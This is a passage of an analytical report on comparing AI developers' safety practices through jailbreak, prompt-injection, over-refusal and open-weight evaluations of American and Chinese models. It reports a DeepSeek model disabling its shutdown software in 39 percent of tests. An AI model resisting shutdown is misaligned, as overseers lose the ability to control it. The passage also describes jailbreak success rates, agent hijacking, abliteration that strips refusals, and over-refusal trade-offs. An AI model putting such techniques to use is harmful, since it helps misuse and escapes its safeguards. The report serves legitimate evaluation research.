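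A tester's account may also affect the result. OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, so Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from them. Someone who sends thousands of jailbreaks from one account looks a lot like a high-risk user, so they might measure a stricter Astra than a new attacker would first encounter. A tester with approved access would measure a looser one. Published results should therefore state the type of account as well as the model's name.

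### What a test reaches

| Route | Refusal training | System prompt | Developer's filters | Developer's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chat application | Yes | The developer's | Yes | Yes |
| API | Yes | The customer's, or none | Often | Often |
| Downloaded weights | Until someone removes it | The user's, or none | No | No |

The last row is the hardest to compare with the others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) faced this problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model. For its safeguard tests, CAISI used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through cloud services with their filters on, but ran the open-weight models on its own servers and added no filters. This matches what users of each model would get, provided they host the open-weight models themselves. CAISI warns that the Chinese developers'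 own APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards.

So the gap CAISI measured combines two differences: how well each company trained its model to refuse, and whether the model was used with a filter. Turning off the closed models' filters would isolate the difference in training, but outsiders need the developer's help to do that.

Private copies run without the developer's filters, and users can also undo the refusal training by changing the model's weights. They can retrain the model or use abliteration, which finds and suppresses the internal pattern that accompanies refusals while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. CAISI therefore treats its prompting results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. An open-weight model that resists every jailbreak in a test may still offer little protection against someone willing to modify it.

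### Releasing weights as a decision

A developer knows all this when it publishes a model's weights, so the decision to publish might seem like evidence of a weak safety culture.

The argument for that view starts with the fact that publishing weights can't be undone. If testers find a serious jailbreak in a hosted model, the company can patch it the same day, suspend the accounts involved or withdraw the model, as Anthropic temporarily did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that has published weights can do none of this for copies already downloaded. It also can't see what people do with them, so it may never learn that its judgement was wrong. A cautious organisation would normally avoid a step it can't reverse and whose results it can't observe.

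Supporters of open release reply that secrecy can harm safety too. Independent researchers can examine an open model's internals and test defences on it without asking permission. Hospitals and small security firms can run it on their own machines, so sensitive data stays on site and no outside company can cut off their access. Wide access also keeps a few firms from controlling a powerful technology. A company could put a high priority on safety and still think these benefits outweigh the added misuse.

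Most of the disagreement is about how much a particular release adds to what attackers already have. If equally capable weights are already public, releasing another set does almost no additional harm, even if its safeguards can be removed. If the model would give thousands of people an ability that only a few experts had before, the benefits to research have to be enormous to justify releasing it. A policy of openness that is reasonable for a small model can therefore be reckless for a very capable one.

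How a company decided to release a model's weights is better evidence of its safety culture than the decision itself. A careful developer would first remove the model's refusals and measure what the altered copy could do, since somebody else will make that copy within days of release. OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before publishing them. A developer that tested only the version with refusals intact would have measured a safeguard that others could soon remove. If it also had reason to think the model dangerous, its failure to test an altered copy would be much stronger evidence about its priorities than a high attack success rate.

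### The price of refusing

The strictness that raises a jailbreak score also hinders legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cybersecurity defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

*Fortress*, a test from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, measures both sides of this trade-off. Experienced red-teamers wrote 500 harmful prompts for its public set, covering weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. For example, the harmful prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and the harmless one for a historical account of that crime.

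Every harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains usable help. Three AI models answer each question, and the majority decides. If a model's answer gets a "yes" on two of five questions, its harm score is 40 percent. A model's risk score is its average harm score over all the harmful prompts, and its over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts it declines. Lower is better for both scores.

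| Model | Developer | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 20.61 | 6.03 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking on | Anthropic | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 38.01 | 4.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 44.18 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | 50.61 | 4.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 53.02 | 2.87 |
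| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Google | 61.68 | 1.58 |

The table covers models from 2024 and 2025, so it is a poor guide to the companies' current products, but it still shows how the two scores are related. Across the 26 models for which Scale AI lists both, the rank correlation between risk and over-refusal is −0.78, which means that safer models generally refused more harmless requests.

Risk scores also differ widely between models from the same company. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within days of each other in April 2025, and GPT-4.1's risk score is more than three times o3's. Part of the gap may be because o3 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4.1 doesn't. Anthropic's risk score nearly tripled from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while over-refusal fell by almost four fifths. Anthropic may have decided that refusing one in five harmless requests was too much, so the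 higher risk score alone doesn't show that it had stopped caring about misuse.

Some models, however, do better than others on both risk and over-refusal. Claude Opus 4 with thinking on had half the risk of Gemini 1.5 Flash and less than half the over-refusal. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage over o3 in risk is within the margin of error, and it refused almost three times as many harmless prompts. A company can accept more risk or more over-refusal to suit its customers, and that choice depends heavily on the product's purpose. Doing better on both scores at once takes ability or targeted work, which is closer to what researchers studying safety culture would want to detect.

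The attack and over-refusal scores have to come from the same version of the product, because an attack result with filters and an over-refusal result without them don't together describe any product on sale. Anthropic's figure of 0 percent over-refusal for Fable 5.1 excludes the filters, which the company admits still block some harmless work. FAR.AI ran its attacks on Fable 5 with the filters on.

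### When permissiveness is the product

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is an example of a model meant to refuse fewer requests. When xAI introduced it in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. In 2025, xAI added an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting for sexualised material.

Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, an older leaderboard, acknowledged that what counts as harm depends partly on a product's purpose. Its example was a companion or dating app, where sexual roleplay may be what adult users want. The same output from a bank's assistant would be a failure. Similar allowance is reasonable for Grok's swearing and crude jokes. Cisco's tests counted profanity as a failure, so some of Grok's poor results there may reflect what xAI set out to build.

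That allowance doesn't cover the technical requests about weapons that Grok 4.5 answered for FAR.AI without a jailbreak, because a chatbot can be rude without helping anyone build a radiological weapon.

The image controversy of early 2026 belongs in the same category. Users of X, the social network in the same corporate group, found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to undress them or put them in bikinis. xAI's own rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, and some days later announced that it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

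A permissive goal could have contributed to these failures without anyone at xAI wanting them. Training a model to refuse less may weaken refusals that the company meant to keep, and an image tool built for sexualised content needs only a small change in its input to produce abuse. But the risk was easy to foresee, and a company with a strong safety culture would have tested for it before launch. xAI's first response is also evidence about its safety culture, because it left the feature working for anyone willing to pay, although paying accounts are easier to trace. Outsiders can't know whether anyone at xAI had warned of the problem.

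Product purpose confounds a safety score when a model does what its developer openly intended and the tester disapproves. It is not a good excuse when the failure breaks the developer's own rules. If the company learns of the harm and protects the product goal anyway, that is fairly strong evidence about its safety culture.

Commercial purposes can make a model stricter, too. Fable 5's filters also look for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic argues that the copies could reach the public without proper safeguards, but the filter protects its business as well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the restrictions on using the model to develop competing frontier models are legitimate but may be partly competitive. A test that credited every refusal to safety would include refusals that may be partly commercial.

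### Comparisons that remain fair

A comparison of developers should use the same access route for each of them. For closed models, that could be the public chat application or the API with default settings, and preferably both, since Fable 5.1's rank among Anthropic's models depended on which was used. An open-weight model should be tested on the developer's own hosted service, if it has one, and again as a copy with the refusals removed. The hosted result can go in the same table as the closed models. The altered copy shows what people can get from the model once its weights are public, and no closed model has an equivalent result.

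Comparisons must also cover the same domain, because a company may have strong safeguards for biology and hardly any for chemistry. Within a domain, testers should check what each developer allows. Trajectory Labs, a contractor that attacked Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had found and patched a security flaw, which Anthropic permits. If testers counted that as a failure, the score would reflect a difference in policy.

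The safest choice is to score only harms that every developer in the comparison says it forbids. Scale AI tried a version of this before retiring its leaderboard in January 2025. It ranked models only on "high harm", meaning answers likely to count as harmful by any standard, and put sexualised content and conspiracy theories in a lower category that didn't affect the ranking. Such a list can be too coarse. Grok's edited photographs were sexualised content, but the people in them were real and hadn't consented, and some were children. A fair list would have to leave out consensual adult fiction and still include those photographs. A test would also have to cover image editing to find them, so none of the jailbreak comparisons of text models could have done so.

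## Evaluations of Chinese models and what explains their results

Almost every confound applies when testers compare Chinese models with American ones. The Chinese models that governments have tested are mostly open-weight, their developers work under different laws, and the most prominent tester is part of a government competing with China. Even so, the published gaps are very large. Some Chinese developers also do much better than others, so researchers can check explanations that treat them as one group.

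### What government testers found

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The American reference models responded to 8 percent.

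CAISI also tested how well agents resist prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hostile instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The announcement gives only the ratio, so the underlying rates could be, for example, 72 percent and 6 percent, or 12 percent and 1 percent.

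TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with tasks such as phishing and malware in 95 to 100 percent of tests using public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models. These gaps are too wide to be due to chance. But a well-known jailbreak can exaggerate the difference between two companies if one has patched it and the other hasn't.

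CAISI's next evaluation in the series, in November 2025, was of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It covered only capability and political censorship, so it has no jailbreak results.

The July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is more useful, and its results are better for the Chinese developer. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and chose the most effective one for each model and task. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. Software that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones.

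To test misuse, CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose and picked the best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, which is fairer than using the same jailbreak on all of them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved developing working exploits but had no openly malicious wording, and it refused none of them.

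That month CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It did not run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

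This is weak evidence about how Moonshot compares with American developers. The testers had the American models' filters switched off to measure maximum capability, so they have no refusal rate to compare with Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 also completed a full network attack in one of ten tries, which undermines the argument Moonshot could make that its model's weaker attacking ability makes strict cyber safeguards less urgent.

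### Tests run in China

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), led by Fudan University in Shanghai, compared Chinese and American models. The team tested five language models on five standard safety benchmarks, then gave each model 100 harmful requests using 30 published jailbreak methods. They also turned three sets of rules (NIST's risk framework, the EU AI Act and Singapore's principles for AI in finance) into test questions. The table shows the percentage of safe or compliant answers.

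| Model | Developer | Standard benchmarks | Under jailbreaks | Compliance with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 91.6 | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 88.1 | 41.2 | 73.5 |
| Doubao 1.8 | ByteDance | 82.1 | 31.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | 80.2 | 33.4 | 77.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 |

The two Chinese models did worst under jailbreaks, but an American model did worst on the other two measures. Ma and colleagues rank Grok last or nearly last on everything in their summary, but it came second under jailbreaks in their own results.

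The team's choice of questions may have lowered the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. For three of the five benchmarks, the team used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to discard easy questions, which would tend to leave questions that Qwen models find hard. On the two benchmarks without this screening, Qwen3-VL got the same scores as GPT-5.2 (92.3 and 96.7 percent). Its low average comes mostly from a screened test of social bias, where it scored 45 percent against GPT-5.2's 98. An Alibaba model, Qwen3Guard, also judged most of the answers.

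Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tests how Chinese models behave as agents. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes the group's 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 39 percent of tests where the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the software that would have shut it down. This fell to 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. The published account doesn't compare DeepSeek with rivals on these tests, so it can't help rank developers, but it shows that critical testing of Chinese models also happens inside China.

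### Weights without the company's filters

CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself, without the company's filters, as it did with GLM-5.2. The best evidence on how much the missing filters matter comes from DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports safety results for the company's models with and without its filter.

The filter compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If anything matches, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 to be checked against written safety standards, and the system can then retract the reply. To test it, DeepSeek's staff wrote 560 questions in Chinese, on topics from discrimination to drug manufacture, and translated them into English. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection.

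| Model | Unsafe answers | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers more often than any other model in the table, but with it R1 did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. On HarmBench, a public test of how models respond to harmful requests, the filter raised R1's safety score from 35.0 to 89.3 percent. DeepSeek says the unfiltered score was low partly because R1 reproduced copyrighted song lyrics when asked.

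These figures allow a rough estimate of how CAISI's result might change with the filter on. The filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2 to 8.5 percent on DeepSeek's own questions and from 65.0 to 10.7 percent on HarmBench. If it removed the same proportions of R1-0528's answers to CAISI's malicious requests, the 94 percent would become

- 94 × 8.5 / 25.2 ≈ 32 percent, or
- 94 × 10.7 / 65.0 ≈ 15 percent.

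Either figure is still well above the American 8 percent, but the missing filter would account for most of the gap. The estimate probably favours DeepSeek, because jailbreaks can reword requests to avoid the keyword list, and because DeepSeek designed both the filter and one of the tests. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, but it also suggests that OpenAI's policy filter played an important part in o3-mini's result.

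One of CAISI's American reference models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If TechRepublic's range of 5 to 12 percent includes it, and CAISI ran it without an added filter, then OpenAI's refusal training alone withstood jailbreaks that DeepSeek's did not. General ability wouldn't explain that difference, because gpt-oss scored 71.2 percent on GPQA and R1-0528 scored 81.3, according to figures CAISI published with its Kimi K2 Thinking results.

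A simple, direct check would be for an outside tester to send the same jailbreaks to DeepSeek's hosted service and to a downloaded copy. CAISI tested only downloaded copies. If the hosted service resisted the jailbreaks, that would show that DeepSeek protects its own product, but not how much the company cares about the copies it gives away. DeepSeek does recommend that others who deploy R1 build a similar filter.

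### Money and copied answers

A small company might want strong safeguards but be unable to afford them. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but its GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models in the same tests. ByteDance, which created TikTok, is far richer, and its Doubao 1.8 scored lowest under jailbreaks in Ma and colleagues' comparison. Different testers produced these two results, so they don't rank Z.ai against ByteDance, but money doesn't seem to explain either result.

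Outsiders have also retrained DeepSeek's own models to refuse more requests. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes versions of the R1 series that refuse harmful requests and jailbreaks, reportedly without losing reasoning ability. In one example meant to show the improvement, the original model answers "What are ways of executing a person?" by listing historical and current methods of execution, as an encyclopedia would, and the retrained model refuses. Some of the improvement may therefore be over-refusal.

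DeepSeek did train R1 for safety. It trained one model to score answers for safety, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and another to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers. But it used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1 as not having had extensive safety training. It also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, which agrees with DeepSeek's own unfiltered figures. Both models come from DeepSeek, so training for reasoning is a more likely cause of the difference than budget or culture.

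To tell whether a company's money or its priorities explain its results, researchers would need to know what share of its resources it spends on safeguards. Z.ai's revenue is public because it has sold shares, but revenue doesn't show how the company divides its budget.

Another possible explanation is distillation. The Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that the US government accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, which China denies. A developer could copy much of a rival model's ability by training its own model on the rival's helpful answers. If the collected answers included few refusals, the new model would learn little about when to refuse.

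An experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company, shows that restrictions can be lost in this way. CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which avoids or distorts politically sensitive subjects. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the new model did not fully inherit the censorship. Asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the new model described internment-type facilities. The experiment concerned political answers, not help with weapons or hacking. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the technique because it sells custom models.

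A proper test would train two copies of one base model, only one of them on a rival's answers, give both the same refusal training and then attack both. Even a clear result would only partly excuse a developer, because it can measure how often its distilled model refuses before releasing it and add refusal training if the model refuses too rarely.

### Laws and definitions of harm

Chinese developers may focus their safety work on what Chinese law requires, which isn't what American testers measure. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. They don't require developers to assess a model's risks based on its capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A company could satisfy such rules by filtering its own app while publishing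 weights with little protection.

DeepSeek's filter has 11 written standards, which give an idea of what the company looks for. The reviewing model must reject answers that break local laws, create extreme social division, predict earthquakes or stock market crashes, or explain how to get around network restrictions. A single item covers weapons, drugs, hacking, fraud and terrorism. Jailbreak tests that cover only weapons and hacking would miss most of what the filter is meant to catch.

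CAISI also counts some political behaviour against Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. But the Chinese government requires companies to review their models closely for politically sensitive content, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. A developer's score on such a test therefore reflects its legal obligations at least as much as its priorities, and should not count as evidence of safety culture.

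Different definitions of harm do not explain the cyber results well, because DeepSeek's own standards forbid advice on hacking, data theft and online fraud, and CAISI's malicious requests were of much the same kind. Not all Chinese developers do badly when tested against foreign rules. Qwen3-VL came second in Ma and colleagues' compliance tests, ahead of Google's model, and Doubao came fourth. On the questions drawn from NIST's framework, xAI's Grok complied 22.7 percent of the time, while both Chinese models complied more than 70 percent of the time. A change in the law, such as a new Chinese duty to protect published weights, would best test the legal explanation. If every developer's safeguards improved soon afterwards, the earlier weakness was probably due more to the rules than to any one company's culture.

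The legal environment more strongly affects what companies publish. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes that Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws found by its newer model, GLM-5.3, but later removed the list and said that future findings would appear in state databases. Anyone judging Z.ai by its openness would mark it down for this, even if the company had no real choice.

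### The language of the test

Ma and colleagues' results give little sign that English-language tests put Chinese models at a disadvantage. If they did, those models should do relatively better on Chinese tests. On Flames, a Chinese benchmark of difficult value questions, Doubao tied with GPT-5.2 at 79 percent, and Qwen3-VL scored 77. On ALERT, an English benchmark, Doubao scored 95 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 92. The team sampled only 100 questions from each benchmark, so differences of two or three points are within the margin of error.

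Language can still have a large effect on a single model's safety. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models were robust against direct harmful requests but vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that their safety differed considerably between Chinese and English. The most extreme language gap was in an American model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which under one attack gave safe answers 97 percent of the time in English and 3 percent in Chinese.

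Political answers also vary with language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Moonshot may have deliberately trained the model to do this, or the model may have absorbed it from Chinese text, which already reflects censorship. To separate the effect of language from that of a developer's safety culture, researchers would have to give every developer's model the same jailbreaks in both languages and have fluent speakers check the translations. Ma and colleagues compared 18 languages, but in that comparison they asked the models to judge whether texts were safe, which is a different skill from refusing a request.

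### An evaluator with a stake in the result

CAISI is not a neutral party. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Its duties include assessing international AI competition, and it is the American industry's main point of contact in the government. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI called Chinese models "adversary AI" in the report, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

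An evaluator with a stake in the result can influence it without falsifying anything, by choosing which models to compare, which tests to run and which figures to put in the headline. The best check is whether people with other interests reach similar conclusions, and on DeepSeek several have. DeepSeek's own paper gives the unfiltered R1 the lowest HarmBench score of any model it compared, a result the company had no reason to exaggerate. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Cisco is also biased, but by a commercial interest that CAISI doesn't share. Ma and colleagues, working mainly in Shanghai, found that both Chinese models they tested resisted jailbreaks less well than all three American ones.

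CAISI's later reports also contain findings that help Chinese companies. In 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than the American model it used for comparison (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not drop those with inconvenient results. Some doubt remains about its capability measurements. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI likely has a political agenda. CAISI claims that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening, but the article points to an independent index on which the gap is roughly constant.

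There is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's unprotected weights are easy to jailbreak, but the size of the gap is less certain. CAISI built its own hijacking and misuse tests for its GLM-5.2 assessment and keeps them private. This stops developers from training on the questions but also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests.

### Differences among Chinese developers

An explanation that applies equally to every Chinese developer can account for a gap between the two countries, but not for differences among Chinese companies. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the same tests, without filters, on models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. All three companies work under the same national law, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the other models, so the cause probably lies in the companies or in the particular models.

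Safety culture is one possible explanation for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, but there are others. CAISI took its 31 hijacking attacks from public sources, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 against them, and the model was less impressive against newly generated attacks. CAISI judges GLM-5.2 "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, but writes only "potentially" in its summary, which covers hijacking and jailbreaks together.

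The advantage also depends on the kind of request. GLM-5.2 refused most questions that sounded malicious, but it worked on every neutrally worded exploit task, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent that work either. Z.ai would therefore rank above Moonshot on malicious questions, but there would be no clear difference between them on exploit development.

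## Comparing successive models from one developer

Z.ai and Moonshot work under the same laws but differ in size, customers and technical approach. Comparing a developer's new model with its own previous one removes more of these differences. An American company that sells mainly to banks will probably still do so a year later, so neither its country nor its customers can explain why its new model is easier to jailbreak than its last one. This comparison is also imperfect, because the models, the tests and the staff all change between releases.

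### What drops out of the comparison

A simple way to set this out is to treat a safety score as a sum of four parts:

score = developer constant + capability + difficulty of the test that year + change in practice

In symbols, for a model from developer d at time t:

S_dt = A_d + bK_dt + T_t + P_dt

The constant A_d covers everything about the company that stays the same, such as its country, business model and broad product purpose. K_dt is the model's general capability, and b is the number of points of safety that go with each point of capability, which may be negative. T_t is lower when the test is harder. P_dt is how far the company's safety work at the time is above or below its usual standard. Subtracting the older model's score from the newer one's removes A_d:

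ΔS = bΔK + ΔT + ΔP

In a hypothetical example, a company's safety score rises from 60 to 75 between models. Greater capability adds 5 points, and a harder test takes away 8. The improvement due to the company's safety practices is then 15 − 5 + 8 = 18 points, which is more than the raw increase of 15.

Measuring the change between a developer's successive models removes whatever stays constant, including the lasting part of its safety culture. A developer that has always been careful and one that has always been careless could both show no change. Successive models can therefore indicate whether a company's practice is improving or slipping, but not which company started from the higher standard.

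### What remains

Changes in a test's difficulty can have a large effect on scores. CASI, a security score that F5 Labs publishes, depends on a set of attack prompts that changes over time. After one such change, CalypsoAI's *Model Leaderboard* recorded a 12.5 percent drop in the average CASI score across all the models it tested. A new model tested after the change might have scored slightly below its predecessor's old result even if it was more robust.

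Grok's scores moved much further. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. In August, it gave the same model 70.28 and the new Grok 4.5 45.20. Grok 4.5's score is 29 points better than Grok 4.3's July score and 25 points worse than Grok 4.3's August score. A change in the attacks may not fully explain the rise in Grok 4.3's score, because Claude Sonnet 5 gained less than 5 points between the two editions, though it had little room to rise. xAI may also have changed the version it served under the name Grok 4.3.

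Developers sometimes change a model without renaming it. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, by the biology software company LatchBio, describes a significant improvement between versions of Grok 4.6 on the company's biosecurity test, which rewards refusing disguised dangerous requests and completing routine ones. Testers comparing two generations should therefore record the date as well as the model's name, and run the same attacks on both models in the same week.

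Running the same attacks on both models can give a misleading comparison if the attacks are old, because the developer may have trained the newer model against them. If the tester instead writes new attacks for each release, the newer model faces more experienced attackers. The best design is to run both the old and the new attacks on both models, which is possible only while the developer still offers the older one.

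Higher capability can also trigger safeguards that the company had already promised. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI's system card for the model, reports that it was the first Instant model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and that the company added safeguards to match. If GPT-5.5 Instant resists attacks better than the previous Instant model, that may be because it crossed a threshold in an existing policy. Keeping to such a policy is some evidence of a strong culture, but it doesn't mean that the culture has become stronger. Adjusting for capability doesn't separate a stronger culture from an existing policy taking effect very well, because the safeguards are added all at once when the model crosses the threshold.

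Staff turnover also makes it hard to tell from a drop in safety scores whether a developer's safety culture has worsened. If a company's best red-teamers leave for a rival, its next model may be easier to jailbreak even though its managers care as much about safety as before. But if the red-teamers leave because managers keep overruling them, the same drop is a sign of a worsening culture.

Factors assumed to be constant across one developer's models can change, including the purpose of its products. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched in July under the company's new name, SpaceXAI, and was available at launch in Grok Build and in Cursor, a programming tool. A company that increasingly serves programmers has more reason to tolerate questions about security flaws, so a comparison with earlier Grok models may no longer hold product purpose constant.

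### Two generations of Grok

FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 come close to the ideal design. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, using the same methods and each model's highest reasoning setting. Attackers had little time to improve in the two weeks between the tests.

In biology, the red-teamer's hand-assembled attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall.

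General capability can't easily explain this pattern. If a more capable model were simply better at recognising disguised requests, it should have improved in chemistry and explosives as well. Comparing the change in biology with the change in the other domains removes any effect of capability that all the domains share. The remaining difference probably comes from how xAI protected the domains, such as extra training or a better filter for biology.

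The improvement may be small, however. Only 10 of 500 attacks on Grok 4.3, or 2 percent, were universal jailbreaks in biology, while 77 percent of the same red-teamer's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. Grok 4.3 was therefore already much harder to break in biology than Grok 4.5 was overall. The count also depends on a sharp cut-off, since an attack that worked on 56 of the 72 biology requests counted as universal but one that worked on 52 did not. A modest fall in each attack's success rate could have removed all ten. The ten attacks may also have shared a few techniques, in which case one fix could have stopped most of them.

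The grader's high miss rate in biology also makes the zero less certain. FAR.AI allowed Grok 4.5 answers of up to 30,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 8,192 for Grok 4.3. The shorter limit cut off fewer than 0.1 percent of answers, so it can hardly have affected the comparison.

xAI's own tests of earlier models also moved in different directions. The table compares figures from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which the company published about five months apart. AgentDojo is a test of prompt injection.

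| xAI's test | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 7% | 0% |
| Same requests with a user's jailbreak | 2% | 1% |
| AgentHarm: harmful agent tasks carried out | 14% | 30% |
| AgentDojo: prompt injections that succeeded | 5% | 33% |

If xAI ran the tests the same way both times, its chat safeguards got slightly better while its agents became more than six times as easy to hijack. The chat results alone would suggest that xAI's safety work was improving.

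xAI seems to have paid attention to biology for some time. Grok 4.1 already had an input filter for restricted biology requests. xAI reports that in a later test by LatchBio, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the dangerous biology tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones, and that no other model in the test scored above 50 percent on both. This is progress in one area, though Grok 4.6 still didn't refuse about two in five of the dangerous tasks. Grok 4.20's filter also covered chemical requests, but FAR.AI later found that Grok 4.5's safeguards were easiest to break in chemistry. So the gains in biology didn't carry over even to the other subject xAI had chosen to filter.

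### Pairs that could not show a change

FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the models before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreaks for any of the four. The result can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI had improved, because the older models already had the best possible score.

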